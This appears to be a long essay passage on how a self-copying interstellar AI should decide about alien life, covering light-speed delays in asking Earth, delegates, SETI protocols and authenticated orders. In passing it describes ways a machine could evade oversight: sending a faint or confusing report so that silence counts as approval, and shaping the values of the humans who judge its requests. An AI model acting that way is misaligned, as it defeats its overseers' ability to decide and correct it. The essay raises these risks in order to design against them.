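In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) doubts that advanced civilizations would expand much. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible. He argues that the urge to fill every niche comes from natural selection, and that a civilization of machines or uploaded minds would no longer have it. Communication delays would also make a large civilization less efficient. A compact civilization wouldn't need other stars for energy, because the gravity of a burnt-out star or black hole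 could provide at least ten times as much as nuclear fusion in a star. Ćirković also fears that the forces needed to run an empire would tempt its rulers to tyranny at home.

He also argues on ethical grounds that colonists would probably replace local ecosystems with their own. Even if they preserved native species in isolated places, they would destroy the wholeness of the habitat. A city-state that sent out only tiny, sterile probes would avoid this problem.

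This objection is strong against fencing off one continent of a living planet but much weaker against reserving the entire star system, because microbes under the ice don't depend on what happens ten light-years away. The argument about motives also has a gap. If machines copy themselves with variations, natural selection starts again, whatever their makers wanted.

Staying home also leaves a civilization with no backup. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that expansion is rational if $pV > c$, where $p$ is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, $V$ is the value of surviving it and $c$ is the cost of the backups. But this argument justifies only a modest expansion, since the thousandth backup adds very little safety. If one in a million systems has life, a civilization that settled 1,000 systems and stopped would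 have about a 0.1% chance of reaching a living one. Makers who want only insurance could avoid most of the problems in this section by limiting the number of copies.

Ćirković himself defends colonization in his later paper. He warns that if humans give it up, they leave the resources to other species, which may fill the universe with very different values and inflict more suffering. Staying home would guarantee that humans don't harm alien life but wouldn't stop anyone else from harming it.

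### When the halt should end

If further tests bring the chance of life in Case A back below the threshold, the machine can start mining. If the life is real, the halt on its world shouldn't expire, because mining would be as destructive in a million years as it is today. The halt should end only if the life dies out naturally and the machine has made sure that nothing survives underground.

The outer parts of a reserve can end sooner. If the society in Case B dies out, the machine no longer needs to set aside the neighbouring systems for it, although other life on the planet still needs protection. If the inhabitants reach those systems, the reserve should become their territory, and the machine should stay out unless they let it in.

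The hardest case is a society that survives but never leaves home. Any deadline for releasing the reserve would be somewhat arbitrary, but the motion of the stars provides a natural one. Neighbouring stars drift past each other at about 30 kilometres a second, or 100 light-years every million years. If the makers define the reserve as a sphere that moves with the home star, it will keep taking in systems that the machine has already settled. They could instead list the systems inside it when the halt begins, and release each one as it drifts out. Most of the outer reserve would then be released within about a million years, which is about 90 times as long as a society expanding at Barlow's pace would need to fill it.

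## Can the machine ask Earth and wait for an answer?

The makers may not want to decide before launch when a reserve should end, or whether a dying society should get help. If *referral* is the default, the machine reports what it has found, leaves such choices to people, and takes no irreversible step while it waits. Distance makes this difficult because no message can travel faster than light.

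Engineers already work with a shorter version of this delay. On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. A command now takes 24 hours to reach it, and the response takes another 24, according to Greenwood (2026) in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*. The probe had stopped sending data four days earlier, and NASA thinks it could take months to find out why. A similar fault in November 2023 wasn't fixed until June 2024, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*. Ten exchanges with the machine in Case A would take 1,200 years, compared with 20 days for Voyager.

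### From nine years to five million

| Where the machine is | Distance in light-years | Shortest wait for an answer | Earth that long ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system | 4.3 | 8.6 years | 2018 |
| Case A, the ocean moon | 60 | 120 years | Before the First World War |
| Case B, the pre-industrial society | 20,000 | 40,000 years | Neanderthals were dying out |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 5 million years | No humans of any species |

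NASA's *Alpha Centauri Stellar System* gives the first distance, and STScI's *NASA's Hubble Traces Hidden History of Andromeda Galaxy* (2025) gives the last. The waits are minimums because they leave no time for people on Earth to decide on an answer. If people complete a long reflection before answering, it could take longer than the messages' journey.

Referral is practical in Case A. Barlow's machines need 1,000 years to build a factory, so a machine building one on a nearby lifeless body could get eight answers from Earth before it finished. It could get at least one answer in that time after a discovery anywhere within 500 light-years of Earth, but that region holds only about 1.2 million of the galaxy's 400 billion systems.

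Even in Case B, the expansion could wait for an answer. Barlow's frontier takes about 2.2 million years to get that far, and an exchange with Earth adds less than 2% to that. But 40,000 years is too long for the inhabitants to wait, since it is about 1,600 of their generations if they live as long as humans do.

### What changes while the message travels

Microbes under the ice in Case A will hardly change in 120 years. The society in Case B could go from ploughs to starships, or die out, in 40,000 years. An order to stay hidden until the inhabitants build telescopes might arrive long after they had built them and found the machine.

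The question may also go out of date. Suppose the machine asks whether to release the microbe that cures a disease but might attack the crops. By the time Earth's yes arrives, the disease may have disappeared, and the machine will have studied the crops for another 40,000 years. Sending a report every year doesn't solve this, because although answers could then arrive every year too, each would still rest on information at least 40,000 years old.

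After forty thousand years, nearly eight times as long as people have had writing, the institution meant to answer may have collapsed, or its successors may no longer know what the machine is for. Haqq-Misra (2023) points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that people already find it hard to manage large projects across a few generations. Whether the successors would have any right to answer is a separate problem.

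One exotic way to keep the same people available is to make time pass slowly for everyone together. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss, 2025) proposes doing this by moving a whole civilization onto ships that travel at almost the speed of light. At 99.99995% of light speed, the people aboard would age only 40 years during the exchange in Case B. But getting a ship to that speed takes about as much energy as would be released by converting 1,000 times its mass entirely into energy, and the machine and the inhabitants would still wait 40,000 years.

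### Making one exchange do the work of many

Many internet protocols depend on a quick back-and-forth between sender and receiver. For interstellar messages, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recommends replacing these with methods developed for slow, unreliable links between planets. It also repeats the researcher Vidal's suggestion that a civilization should send a large language model instead of a short greeting. The recipients could then question the model for years while they waited for the next message.

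An expanding AI could do the same in its report. It could send a copy of itself that had studied the moon or the society, and people at home could question the copy without waiting. Hein and Baxter also describe a probe that sends back a "world model", a simulation of the system it has explored, on which people could run experiments. This would be especially useful in Case A, where someone at home might think of a chemical explanation that the machine had missed and test it on the model.

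Earth could also attach conditions to its answer. For example, it could let the machine release the cure if the disease still kills many children and a trial on one island has shown no damage to crops. The machine is still deferring to people, because they have made the choice and it only checks the conditions. This works as long as people can foresee which conditions will matter. They probably can over 120 years, but over 40,000 years they are in much the same position as the makers were before launch, except that they know which society they are writing the rules for.

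### When an answer can never arrive

Some questions sent from one galaxy to another will never get an answer, because the universe's accelerating expansion eventually carries the galaxies out of each other's reach. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates where this happens.

Olson starts from the event horizon, the farthest that light leaving Earth today can ever reach, about 16.6 billion light-years away on a scale that expands with the universe. (Ord gets 16.5 billion from slightly different data.) Olson calls this distance $R_{max}$ and, for anything that takes time, subtracts the distance light could have covered in that time.

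Suppose a craft travels at a speed $v$, as a fraction of the speed of light, to a galaxy at distance $R$. Light could have gone $R/v$ in the same time, so the trip uses $R/v$ of the budget. Each one-way signal between the new colony and home then uses $R$. If the budget allows exactly $n$ signals, starting with the colony's first report, then

$$\frac{R_n}{v} + nR_n = R_{max}.$$

Solving for the distance gives

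$$R_n = \frac{vR_{max}}{1 + vn}.$$

With $n = 0$, this is the distance to the furthest galaxy the machines can ever settle, $R_0 = vR_{max}$. $R_1$ is the furthest distance from which a machine can report home, and $R_2$ is the furthest at which it can also receive a reply. If the machines travel at half the speed of light, these distances are 8.3, 5.5 and 4.2 billion light-years.

The share of the final territory that can exchange at least $n$ signals with home is then

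$$\left(\frac{R_n}{R_0}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{(1 + vn)^3}.$$

| Expansion speed, as a fraction of light speed | Can report home | Can also receive a reply | Can also respond to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| 1 (the upper limit) | 12.5% | 3.7% | 1.6% |

If the machine expands at more than 26% of light speed, machines in most of the territory it finally occupies can't report home. At nearly the speed of light, machines in more than 96% of that territory can never receive an answer to a question they send to Earth. A machine there that referred its decision to Earth would wait for ever. Because the condition for ending the default can't be met, the makers have in effect permanently banned the machine from taking irreversible steps. They might accept that, but they should know that they are choosing it.

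The result assumes that signals travel at the speed of light and spacecraft travel more slowly, that dark energy stays roughly constant, that the frontier advances at a steady speed in coordinates that expand with the universe, and that no other civilization gets in its way. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, the budget could be unlimited and every question might eventually get an answer. A late launch would reduce the number of galaxies the machines settle but wouldn't change the shares, because $R_{max}$ cancels out of the formula.

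The formula also counts replies that would take tens of billions of years to arrive. In *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, Heyl (2013) calculated that a crew flying to a distant galaxy and back at almost the speed of light would return about 36 billion years after they left if they went 90% of the way to the theoretical limit, and about 72 billion years after if they went 99% of the way. The Sun will have become a white dwarf long before either date. An exchange of messages that came equally close to the limit would end just as late. Ord explains that the signals would also arrive fainter and slowed down. For a machine that had travelled at nearly light speed to nine-tenths of the distance $R_2$, a reply that took a year to send would take about four years to receive.

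The limit hardly matters for nearby galaxies. Gravity holds together the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, including Andromeda, so they never drift out of contact. NGC 300, a large galaxy just outside the group, could exchange about 2,770 signals with the Milky Way. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70.

### A rival that arrives before the reply

To apply this to Case C, Olson's equation can be rearranged to give the number of signals at a known distance:

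$$n = \frac{R_{max}}{R} - \frac{1}{v}.$$

A machine that has travelled a billion light-years at 90% of light speed has time for $16.6 - 1.1 = 15.5$ one-way messages between itself and Earth, enough for seven questions and seven answers. But the first answer takes more than two billion years to arrive, while a frontier that appears to be ten light-years away is actually much closer and arrives in about 13 months.

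In Case C, the machine should still send Earth a report as a warning, even though asking a question would be useless. If the frontier continued towards Earth at the same speed, the report would arrive roughly 100 million years before the frontier did.

People could decide about such a meeting in advance if they knew about the other civilization before launch. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) considers a young civilization that can already see another's territory when it sets out. It would see that territory as it was perhaps a billion years earlier, but it could still debate the meeting properly and send the machines with instructions.

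### Slower machines or a shorter range

Slower machines would leave a larger share of their territory within reach of an answer. At Barlow's 1% of light speed, the share is 94%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the share rises only when the machines fail to reach the distant galaxies at all. With Ord's estimate of 20 billion galaxies within the horizon, the numbers are roughly these:

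| Policy | Galaxies settled | Galaxies that can receive a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly light speed, no limit on range | 20 billion | 740 million |
| 20% of light speed, no limit on range | 160 million | 58 million |
| Nearly light speed, stopping at 5.5 billion light-years | 740 million | 740 million |

Whether the machine slows down or travels fast and stops at $R_2$, it genuinely defers to humanity, at least where a reply is possible. But slowing down cuts the number of galaxies in contact by more than nine-tenths, so traveling fast and stopping at $R_2$ is much better.

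A limit of 5.5 billion light-years guarantees only that the answer will eventually arrive. Makers who want answers within ten million years would have to set the limit at five million light-years, twice the distance to Andromeda, and those who want answers within 1,000 years would have to set it at 500 light-years, well inside the Milky Way.

How much a range limit gives up depends on why the makers are expanding. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might collect resources from across the cosmos even if it cared only about its home planet. Olson replies that it would gain nothing from any galaxy beyond $R_1$, because nothing from there could ever get back. Makers who want people to approve every irreversible step have a similar reason to stop at $R_2$. Others may value distant settlements for their own sake, much as people care about descendants they will never meet. For them, the range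 limit gives up 96% of the possible territory, and they will want some way for the machine to decide locally.

### Ruling from a distance

Existing law sets no distance limit on a government's responsibility. Haqq-Misra explains that the Outer Space Treaty requires states to give private missions "authorization and continuing supervision", and that states keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch and register. The launching state would therefore still be legally in charge of a machine in Case B, though in practice it could only supervise by reading reports that were 20,000 years old. It is also unclear whether the state would have jurisdiction over a copy that another copy had built from extraterrestrial ore, since nobody launched that copy from Earth.

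A world government for space wouldn't necessarily help, and Haqq-Misra doubts that the major spacefaring states would accept one. Several countries, including the United States, have stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because they didn't want to give an international body authority over seabed mining. Haqq-Misra suggests testing any plan for interstellar government against the Outer Space Treaty, what states have accepted in the past, and the physical limits of space. Direct rule from Earth fits the treaty and past practice well, especially if a single state launches the machine, but it fails the physical test. Haqq-Misra thinks communication delays may make some local autonomy inevitable.

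Distance also removes the threat of force. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) observes that a conqueror couldn't control colonies so far away that light takes more than a lifetime to reach them. Because messages would be slow and threats wouldn't be credible, a single species would split into many cultures.

### Regional decision centres

The makers could plan for this by founding decision centres as the expansion proceeds. With about 3,000 centres, nearly every star in the Milky Way could be within 1,000 light-years of one. The wait in Case B would then fall from 40,000 years to at most 2,000. Further out, a centre in each group of galaxies could always answer the machines in that group, because gravity holds the group together.

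People who study Mars settlements have already considered some of the difficulties. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (2025) points out that emergencies may leave no time for a vote, that whoever controls the life-support equipment could abuse that power, and that a self-sufficient settlement might declare independence. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) describes a proposal to write the rules into a founding charter before departure. It adds that even well-governed settlements would still have to work out how to deal with one another.

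Because of that gap, two centres might give opposite orders about the same reserve, or a machine seeking permission to mine might ask whichever centre was more likely to agree. The charter should therefore assign every system to one centre before any machine arrives there.

It is less clear who would work in the centres, because Barlow's machines don't carry people. Hein and Baxter discuss ships that would raise the first settlers from frozen embryos, or from cells containing DNA printed from transmitted data. The machine would have to bring these children up, and Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint particular values on them. They mention James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, in which robots raise children at Alpha Centauri. The children form a society that has no hierarchy and treats goods as free, and later arrivals from Earth find it hard to accept. A worse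 problem for a decision centre is that if the machine educates the people who will judge its requests, it can teach them to approve those requests. The staff should therefore come from an existing centre and travel as adults.

A centre with independent human staff defers to humans, but only to the few who live nearby. People on Earth could overrule it only after thousands of years, and people beyond $R_2$ could never appeal to Earth. Makers who choose this remedy are trusting a charter and a line of descent, and they should expect the centres to diverge.

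### Sending a delegate

Earth could send an AI to answer on people's behalf. Hein and Baxter describe a "traveling AI" that moves from one probe to another as a radio signal and adapts to each new system. Engineers already update the software on distant spacecraft, and sending an AI would be a much larger update.

A delegate that the machine carries from launch can answer immediately, but it knows no more than the machine does about what people now want. By the time of Case B, its knowledge would be 2.2 million years out of date. It could still be a useful check if it could veto irreversible steps and had no interest in settlement, but this arrangement is still *own judgement* divided between two minds, even if one of them is called humanity's representative.

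Earth could also train a delegate after reading the machine's report and transmit it in place of an answer. The delegate would take just as long to arrive, but it could then answer further questions on site. In Case B, ten successive questions would take 400,000 years by message, whereas a delegate could answer the first after 40,000 years and the rest soon afterwards. It would also have learned from people who knew about the discovery.

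A third possibility is for Earth to transmit a new delegate to every region once a century, without waiting for a question. When the machine in Case B found the society, the latest delegate would be about 20,000 years out of date and could answer at once. It would know nothing about this society, but it would know far more about what people had come to want than the original makers did.

Regular transmissions could reach places that can't report home. If the machine expanded at half the speed of light, its most distant settlements would be 8.3 billion light-years away, well beyond $R_1$. A delegate would reach them if it left Earth within about 12 billion years of the launch.

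Before the telegraph, ambassadors often had to act without fresh orders, but their governments could recall them after reading their reports. A delegate defers to humanity in the same way as long as it has clear limits and people at home can replace it. They can replace it as far away as $R_2$. Between $R_2$ and $R_1$, people could learn of a mistake, but too late to correct it there, though they might improve the delegates they sent elsewhere. Beyond $R_1$, they will never find out what the delegate decided. Olson compares settling that region to colonising the inside of a black hole. A delegate there acts on its own judgement, however recently people trained it.

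Sandberg and two colleagues suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that it may be rational for a civilization to leave room for other theories of value, especially where that is easy, if it has to fix its colonization plan early and can't renegotiate it. A delegate beyond $R_1$ could follow this advice by leaving living worlds intact, even if its own values gave it no reason to.

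## Who would answer, and with what authority?

No institution has the job of answering an expanding AI. The closest thing to a rule is a set of principles for astronomers who detect an alien civilization. Any answer that people send has no more authority than they do, and a delegate trained on Earth has no more authority than the people who trained it.

### The rule astronomers already have

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026) sets out what researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) should do after a discovery. They should first confirm it, ideally with different instruments at several organisations, and then report it openly to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They should not reply until there have been consultations, through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, on whether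 to reply and what to say.

The machine in Case B could follow the declaration by checking its finding with a second set of instruments, reporting home and staying silent. But the declaration's restriction covers only replies, so the machine could comply and still release its engineered microbe. The declaration also covers only intelligent life, so it doesn't apply to the ocean moon in Case A.

It also doesn't apply to messages people send before they have detected anyone. *The Search for Technosignatures* notes that people have sent a few such messages since 1962, without the consent of most humans, and that no policy limits them. Launching an expanding AI would be a similar act with much larger consequences.

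The declaration has no legal force. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) describes itself in a press release as a non-governmental organisation. Astronomy's *The real disclosure day* (2026) reported that no government may reply without consultation, but the academy can't stop one from doing so. Garrett (2026), who led the revision, concedes in *Beyond the Beacon* that openness binds only those who choose it, and that states and corporations aren't parties to the protocols.

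Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they chose to have no signatories and to treat the text as the shared responsibility of the field. They invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses. This approach is reasonable for a professional code, but the academy also holds that the decision to reply belongs to all of humanity.

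The declaration leaves the procedure for the consultations to a separate agreement. SETI researchers drafted principles for replies in 1995 and presented them to a UN committee in 2000, but there is still no agreed procedure. Nobody has settled who would vote, how large a majority they would need, or what happens if they never agree. Crawford doubts that the UN in its present form could provide the leadership, and wants much stronger institutions of global governance.

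### The case for reflecting first

Even a well-designed body would need to know its goal, and supporters of the long reflection want humanity to work that out first. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main statements of the idea. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then spend centuries or more considering what kind of future would be best. Ordinary life and progress would continue, much as they did during the Renaissance. People would need to be confident enough about the broad aim before each irreversible step, but they wouldn't need to have finished reflecting. Ord would allow even longer before settling other galaxies.

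The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a long reflection in which ten billion people debate for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million years. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats it as one version of a broader goal, a society on course for an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is.

The argument starts from the premise that people are probably making serious moral mistakes now. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, adds that if people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across it, and that if they settled it today, they might spread factory farming. Factory farming is the more worrying example here, because people who are wrong about how to treat pigs could easily be wrong about how to treat aliens.

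Settlement could then make the mistakes permanent. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill warns in his book *What We Owe the Future* that the first settlers' laws and distribution of power could determine who gets to use other worlds. This warning applies even more strongly to an expanding AI, because every factory starts with the same instructions.

The argument also assumes that reflection improves people's judgement. *For A Deep Reflection* contends that anyone who doubts this should want less thought before big decisions, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. That doesn't follow, because extra thought might stop helping after a while. MacAskill hopes that, if there is a correct answer, well-informed people with enough time would come to agree on it, but Forethought's *Better Futures* includes an argument against expecting such agreement.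 Lukas Gloor, another writer in MichaelA's collection, points out that careful, modest people are most likely to be in charge in futures that were already going well. A plan to reflect does not stop a careless group from launching anyway.

Finally, the losses from waiting have to be small enough to accept. At Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year, 10,000 years of reflection would lose only one part in 500,000 of the reachable galaxies. The risk of disaster during that time could matter far more. Suppose each year of waiting carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that humanity would have survived if it had already spread. Over 10,000 years, that risk adds up to about 1%, which is 5,000 times the fraction of galaxies lost. This is why Ord wants humanity to become safe before it starts reflecting.

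*For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI could shorten the wait by making more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. But MacAskill wants AI systems to supply the arguments and people to make the judgements, and thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and do it. The pace would then depend on people, because even if an AI wrote a thousand years of philosophy in a year, nobody could read it all or change their mind that fast.

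### Who would enforce the pause?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that a pause would need far more control than its supporters realise. Small choices by many people add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take what amounts to a world government. People living under it might come to see a static world as ideal, and if ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever. The objection is awkward for MacAskill, who counts a world government among the things that could lock in one set of values.

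One commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thought the pause need only prevent changes that are irreversible even in principle. Another answered that reversibility is a question of how much it would take to undo a change, so it isn't clear that anything except extinction would qualify. Others thought an endless pause would still be better than the likely alternatives, such as extinction, or pointed out that most of human history was nearly static.

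Hanson's objection is weaker against a ban on launching expanding AIs, because people could still change everything else. A launch would also be hard to hide, because accelerating one of Barlow's ten-million-tonne machines to 1% of the speed of light takes about $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ joules, or roughly 75 years of the world's present energy use.

But smaller probes would need less energy, and one launch is enough to start the expansion. If there is a 1% chance each century that somebody launches without permission, the ban has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000. A shorter period of reflection would therefore need much less control. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists strong global coordination and a defensive advantage as alternatives to world government. A defensive advantage wouldn't help much here, because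 a group can launch a probe without attacking anyone.

The veto is harder to deal with. Ord suggests requiring a large supermajority for options that would close off many others. If launching needed a two-thirds vote, a little over a third of the voters could block it forever, as Hanson fears. One solution is to lower the threshold over time, perhaps to a simple majority after 1,000 years. Opponents would then have a long time to make their case, but a minority couldn't block a launch indefinitely.

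### Before the launch or after it

People could reflect first, then launch the machines with settled instructions. Or they could launch now, reflect while the machines travel, and have the machines stop and wait at each discovery.

| | Reflect first | Launch and hold |
|---|---|---|
| What people know about the discovery when they decide | Nothing | Whatever the machine reported |
| How long the machine waits for an answer | No time | At least the round trip to Earth |
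| What happens if people never agree | No machine leaves | Living worlds stay untouched, but expansion goes on elsewhere |
| What is most likely to go wrong | The instructions don't fit the case | The answer comes too late or not at all |

Reflecting first avoids the problem of slow signals, because the machine carries the conclusions with it. But people must then give instructions for situations nobody has seen. While they reflect, they could collect some evidence by sending probes that can't copy themselves. At 1% of the speed of light, these probes could report on every system within 99 light-years during a 10,000-year reflection. That is about 9,300 systems. If one system in a million has life, the chance that any of these does is less than 1%.

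People could also practise on invented cases. Garrett describes *A Sign in Space*, a project that transmitted a simulated alien message for the public to decode. Thousands of volunteers extracted the signal within days, but they needed another year to decode the image, a diagram of amino acids. Similar exercises could show where two instructions conflict, though they would cover only situations the organisers had thought of.

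If people launch first, they can judge a real case from a report. But the reflection was meant to come before steps such as the launch, and after 10,000 years people might conclude that they should never have expanded. The damage would depend on the machines' speed. At Barlow's pace, the frontier would by then be 91 light-years away, and the machines would have reached about 7,300 of the galaxy's 400 billion systems. An order to stop would catch up with them in less than a century. Machines that travelled at 99% of the speed of light, with no long stops, would reach every star in the galaxy more than 9,000 years before the order did.

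One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* argued that people should reflect while they expand, since reasoning without evidence from the world tends to go wrong. This plan is sensible for slow machines that will obey later orders. Fast machines should stay at home until people have at least decided whether to expand and what the machines must never destroy. The machines could still wait and ask people about questions that remain undecided.

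### Who speaks for the aliens?

In both plans, only humans decide. The declaration asks researchers to recognise humanity's interests in a discovery but doesn't mention the aliens' interests.

*What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) summarises a talk by the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who helped to revise the declaration. Denning argued that archaeologists learn to resist making up stories about people they can't interview. She said SETI researchers risk making up such stories about aliens, and that their speculation could influence how everyone interprets a real discovery. Anyone on Earth who claimed to know what the inhabitants of Case B want would run the same risk.

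Courts sometimes appoint a guardian to represent a child who is too young to speak for themselves. The body that answers the machine could likewise appoint two advocates for the inhabitants, one to argue that they would want the cure and one to argue that they would refuse it. Both would have to work from the same recordings, so each could point out where the other was inventing things. In Case A, microbes presumably have no opinions, so an advocate could argue only that they should be left to live and evolve.

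Getting better evidence of what the inhabitants want would require watching them more closely, and Denning asks when study becomes surveillance. Recording what people say in a public market seems easier to defend than recording what they say at home, although the home recordings might reveal more about whether they would accept help from a stranger.

The advocates' powers should also be limited. Colonial rulers often claimed to know what was good for the people they ruled, so an advocate's word shouldn't be enough to authorise an irreversible act, though it could be enough to delay one. The delay would need a time limit, because in Case B people die of the disease in the meantime.

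### Would our descendants still have the right to decide?

In Case B, whoever reads the report would live about 2.2 million years after the launch, roughly seven times as long as our species has existed. They might be a different species or a society of machines, and they might care about things the makers would find strange or repellent.

If the makers tell the machine to accept answers only from people who share their values, they defeat the purpose of asking. Slave-owning makers in 1700 could have used the same rule to make a machine ignore everyone who opposed slavery. But if the machine obeys whoever controls Earth, a dictator could give it orders, and so could an AI that had wiped out humanity.

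A better rule would look at how people reached the answer. The makers could require the reply to include its reasons, the main objections, and evidence that opponents were free to speak. From 20,000 light-years away the machine couldn't check much of this, and a dictator could fake all of it. The machine should therefore accept an order to hold back more readily than an order to destroy something. If the order to leave a moon alone turns out to be illegitimate, a later authority can cancel it. The exception is an emergency such as the approaching asteroid, when holding back could not be undone.

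### How the machine knows who is calling

Anyone with a large enough transmitter could pretend to speak for Earth. Garrett expects that even a simple alien signal could prompt companies or self-appointed spokespeople to reply on humanity's behalf. They would have at least as much reason to answer a machine asking permission to mine a moon.

The usual protection against forged orders is a digital signature. Earth signs its messages with a secret key, and the machine checks them with a matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures, so nobody could learn to forge orders by taking the machine apart. To stop one government or company from giving orders alone, the makers could split the secret key among ten institutions and require at least six of them to sign.

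Suppose ten institutions each hold part of a signing key, and any six can sign together. If each independently has a 10% chance of being controlled by someone who wants to misuse the key, the chance that at least six are is about 1 in 7,000. But if each independently has a 50% chance of having lost its part, the chance that six can still sign is only 38%. Over tens of thousands of years, losing the key is probably the greater danger, and a rule that makes forgery harder also makes it more likely that no one can sign an answer.

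Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and somebody may find a way within 2.2 million years. The machine should therefore also check that each answer contains a fingerprint of the report it responds to, so that nobody can reuse permission to mine one moon for another. It should check when the answer arrives, too. In Case B, a real answer takes at least 40,000 years, so anyone who responds sooner must be closer than Earth.

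The machine should sign its reports as well, since people may send a genuine answer to a forged question. The declaration already calls for tamper-proof records of a discovery. These measures don't prove that the people who hold the keys have any right to them.

### If nobody answers

The machine may never receive a reply. People on Earth might have died out, lost the keys or missed the report, or they might still be arguing. Under the declaration, researchers stay silent for as long as the consultations last, with no deadline. Barlow's rule for new probes is similar in that it treats a thousand years without approval as a refusal.

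The machine should treat silence as a no when asking to mine the moon in Case A, where it would give up at most one system. If silence counted as a yes, the machine would benefit from failing to get through. To get the moon's metals, it could send its report with a weak transmitter, or make the report so long and confusing that nobody replied in time.

Earth could make silence easier to interpret by sending every region a signed message once a century, saying only that people are still there and considering questions. Nobody would have to agree on anything first. If these messages had already stopped arriving when the machine in Case B found the society, it would know at once that an answer was unlikely. If Earth stopped sending them on the day the machine sent its report, the machine would learn this 20,000 years later instead of waiting 40,000 years for a reply.

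Without such messages, the machine can only infer what has happened from how long it has waited. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Earth will answer, and that the answer is equally likely to come at any time in the 10,000 years after the earliest possible date. The chance falls to one in three after 5,000 years of silence, and to one in eleven after 9,000. The makers could use an estimate like this to set a date for the machine to stop waiting.

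When that date passes, the machine shouldn't treat every ban as lifted. It could first ask the nearest decision centre, if there is one. If there isn't, it should keep protecting the moon in Case A and keep its standing permission to deflect asteroids. It would still have to decide whether to provide the cure in Case B, where the inhabitants' children are still dying of the disease, the machine has learned all it can about the crops, and nobody is going to advise it.

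## When should the machine decide for itself?

The machine in Case B could have decided about the cure from the start if its makers had chosen *own judgement* as the default, and they would have had some good reasons for that choice.

The machine has watched the inhabitants for thousands of years and knows their crops, languages and quarrels better than anyone on Earth could. It can also act within hours. Rules written before launch break down in cases the makers didn't foresee. Suppose they forbid any landing on a living moon, and one of the machine's orbiters fails and crashes there. Its radioactive power source starts to melt through the ice towards the ocean. The machine could land a robot to remove the power source, but the rule forbids it. A machine with some judgement would see that obeying the rule would do the damage it was meant to prevent.

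A more ambitious argument is that the machine might be better at ethics than its makers, because it could consider every moral argument ever written down and has no livelihood to protect. That may be true, but it would be hard to confirm. A simple program can check every line of a mathematical proof the machine produces, but if the machine concludes that alien microbes don't matter, people can check that only with their own moral judgement, which the machine is supposed to improve on.

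### Whose values?

The makers could give the machine a fixed list of human principles. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) objected in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that human motivation has hundreds of parts, so a list of ten leaves out nearly all of them. A machine with such a list might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. A list also preserves its writers' mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle.

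Yudkowsky's alternative starts from a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but giving him box B would follow what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It then acts where those wishes agree. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who share it, so a firm objection from 10% of people might outweigh a mild, confused preference from 60%.

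The AI's predictions get less reliable the further it extrapolates. Yudkowsky wanted that unreliability to weaken instructions to do something much faster than instructions not to do something. For example, if humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI would have a decent reason not to destroy cheesecake but a poor reason to fill the world with it. When the predictions become too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

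An expanding AI could use the bias towards "no", but it can't call a programmer. In Case B, it would also be extrapolating from old records, because everyone alive at launch is long dead.

The inhabitants' wishes wouldn't count directly. CEV extrapolates only humans who are alive when the AI runs it, so aliens matter to the extent that those humans would care about them. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other intelligent species. The first is that some may have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive. The second is that if including them is a good idea, they can be added later through humanity's extrapolated wishes. The third is that they aren't here to protest being left out.

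The last reason is weak in Case B, where the inhabitants are the people most affected and could protest if the machine weren't hiding. Human infants and uncontacted tribes are equally powerless, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will have to live in the future that the AI shapes, and the inhabitants will too.

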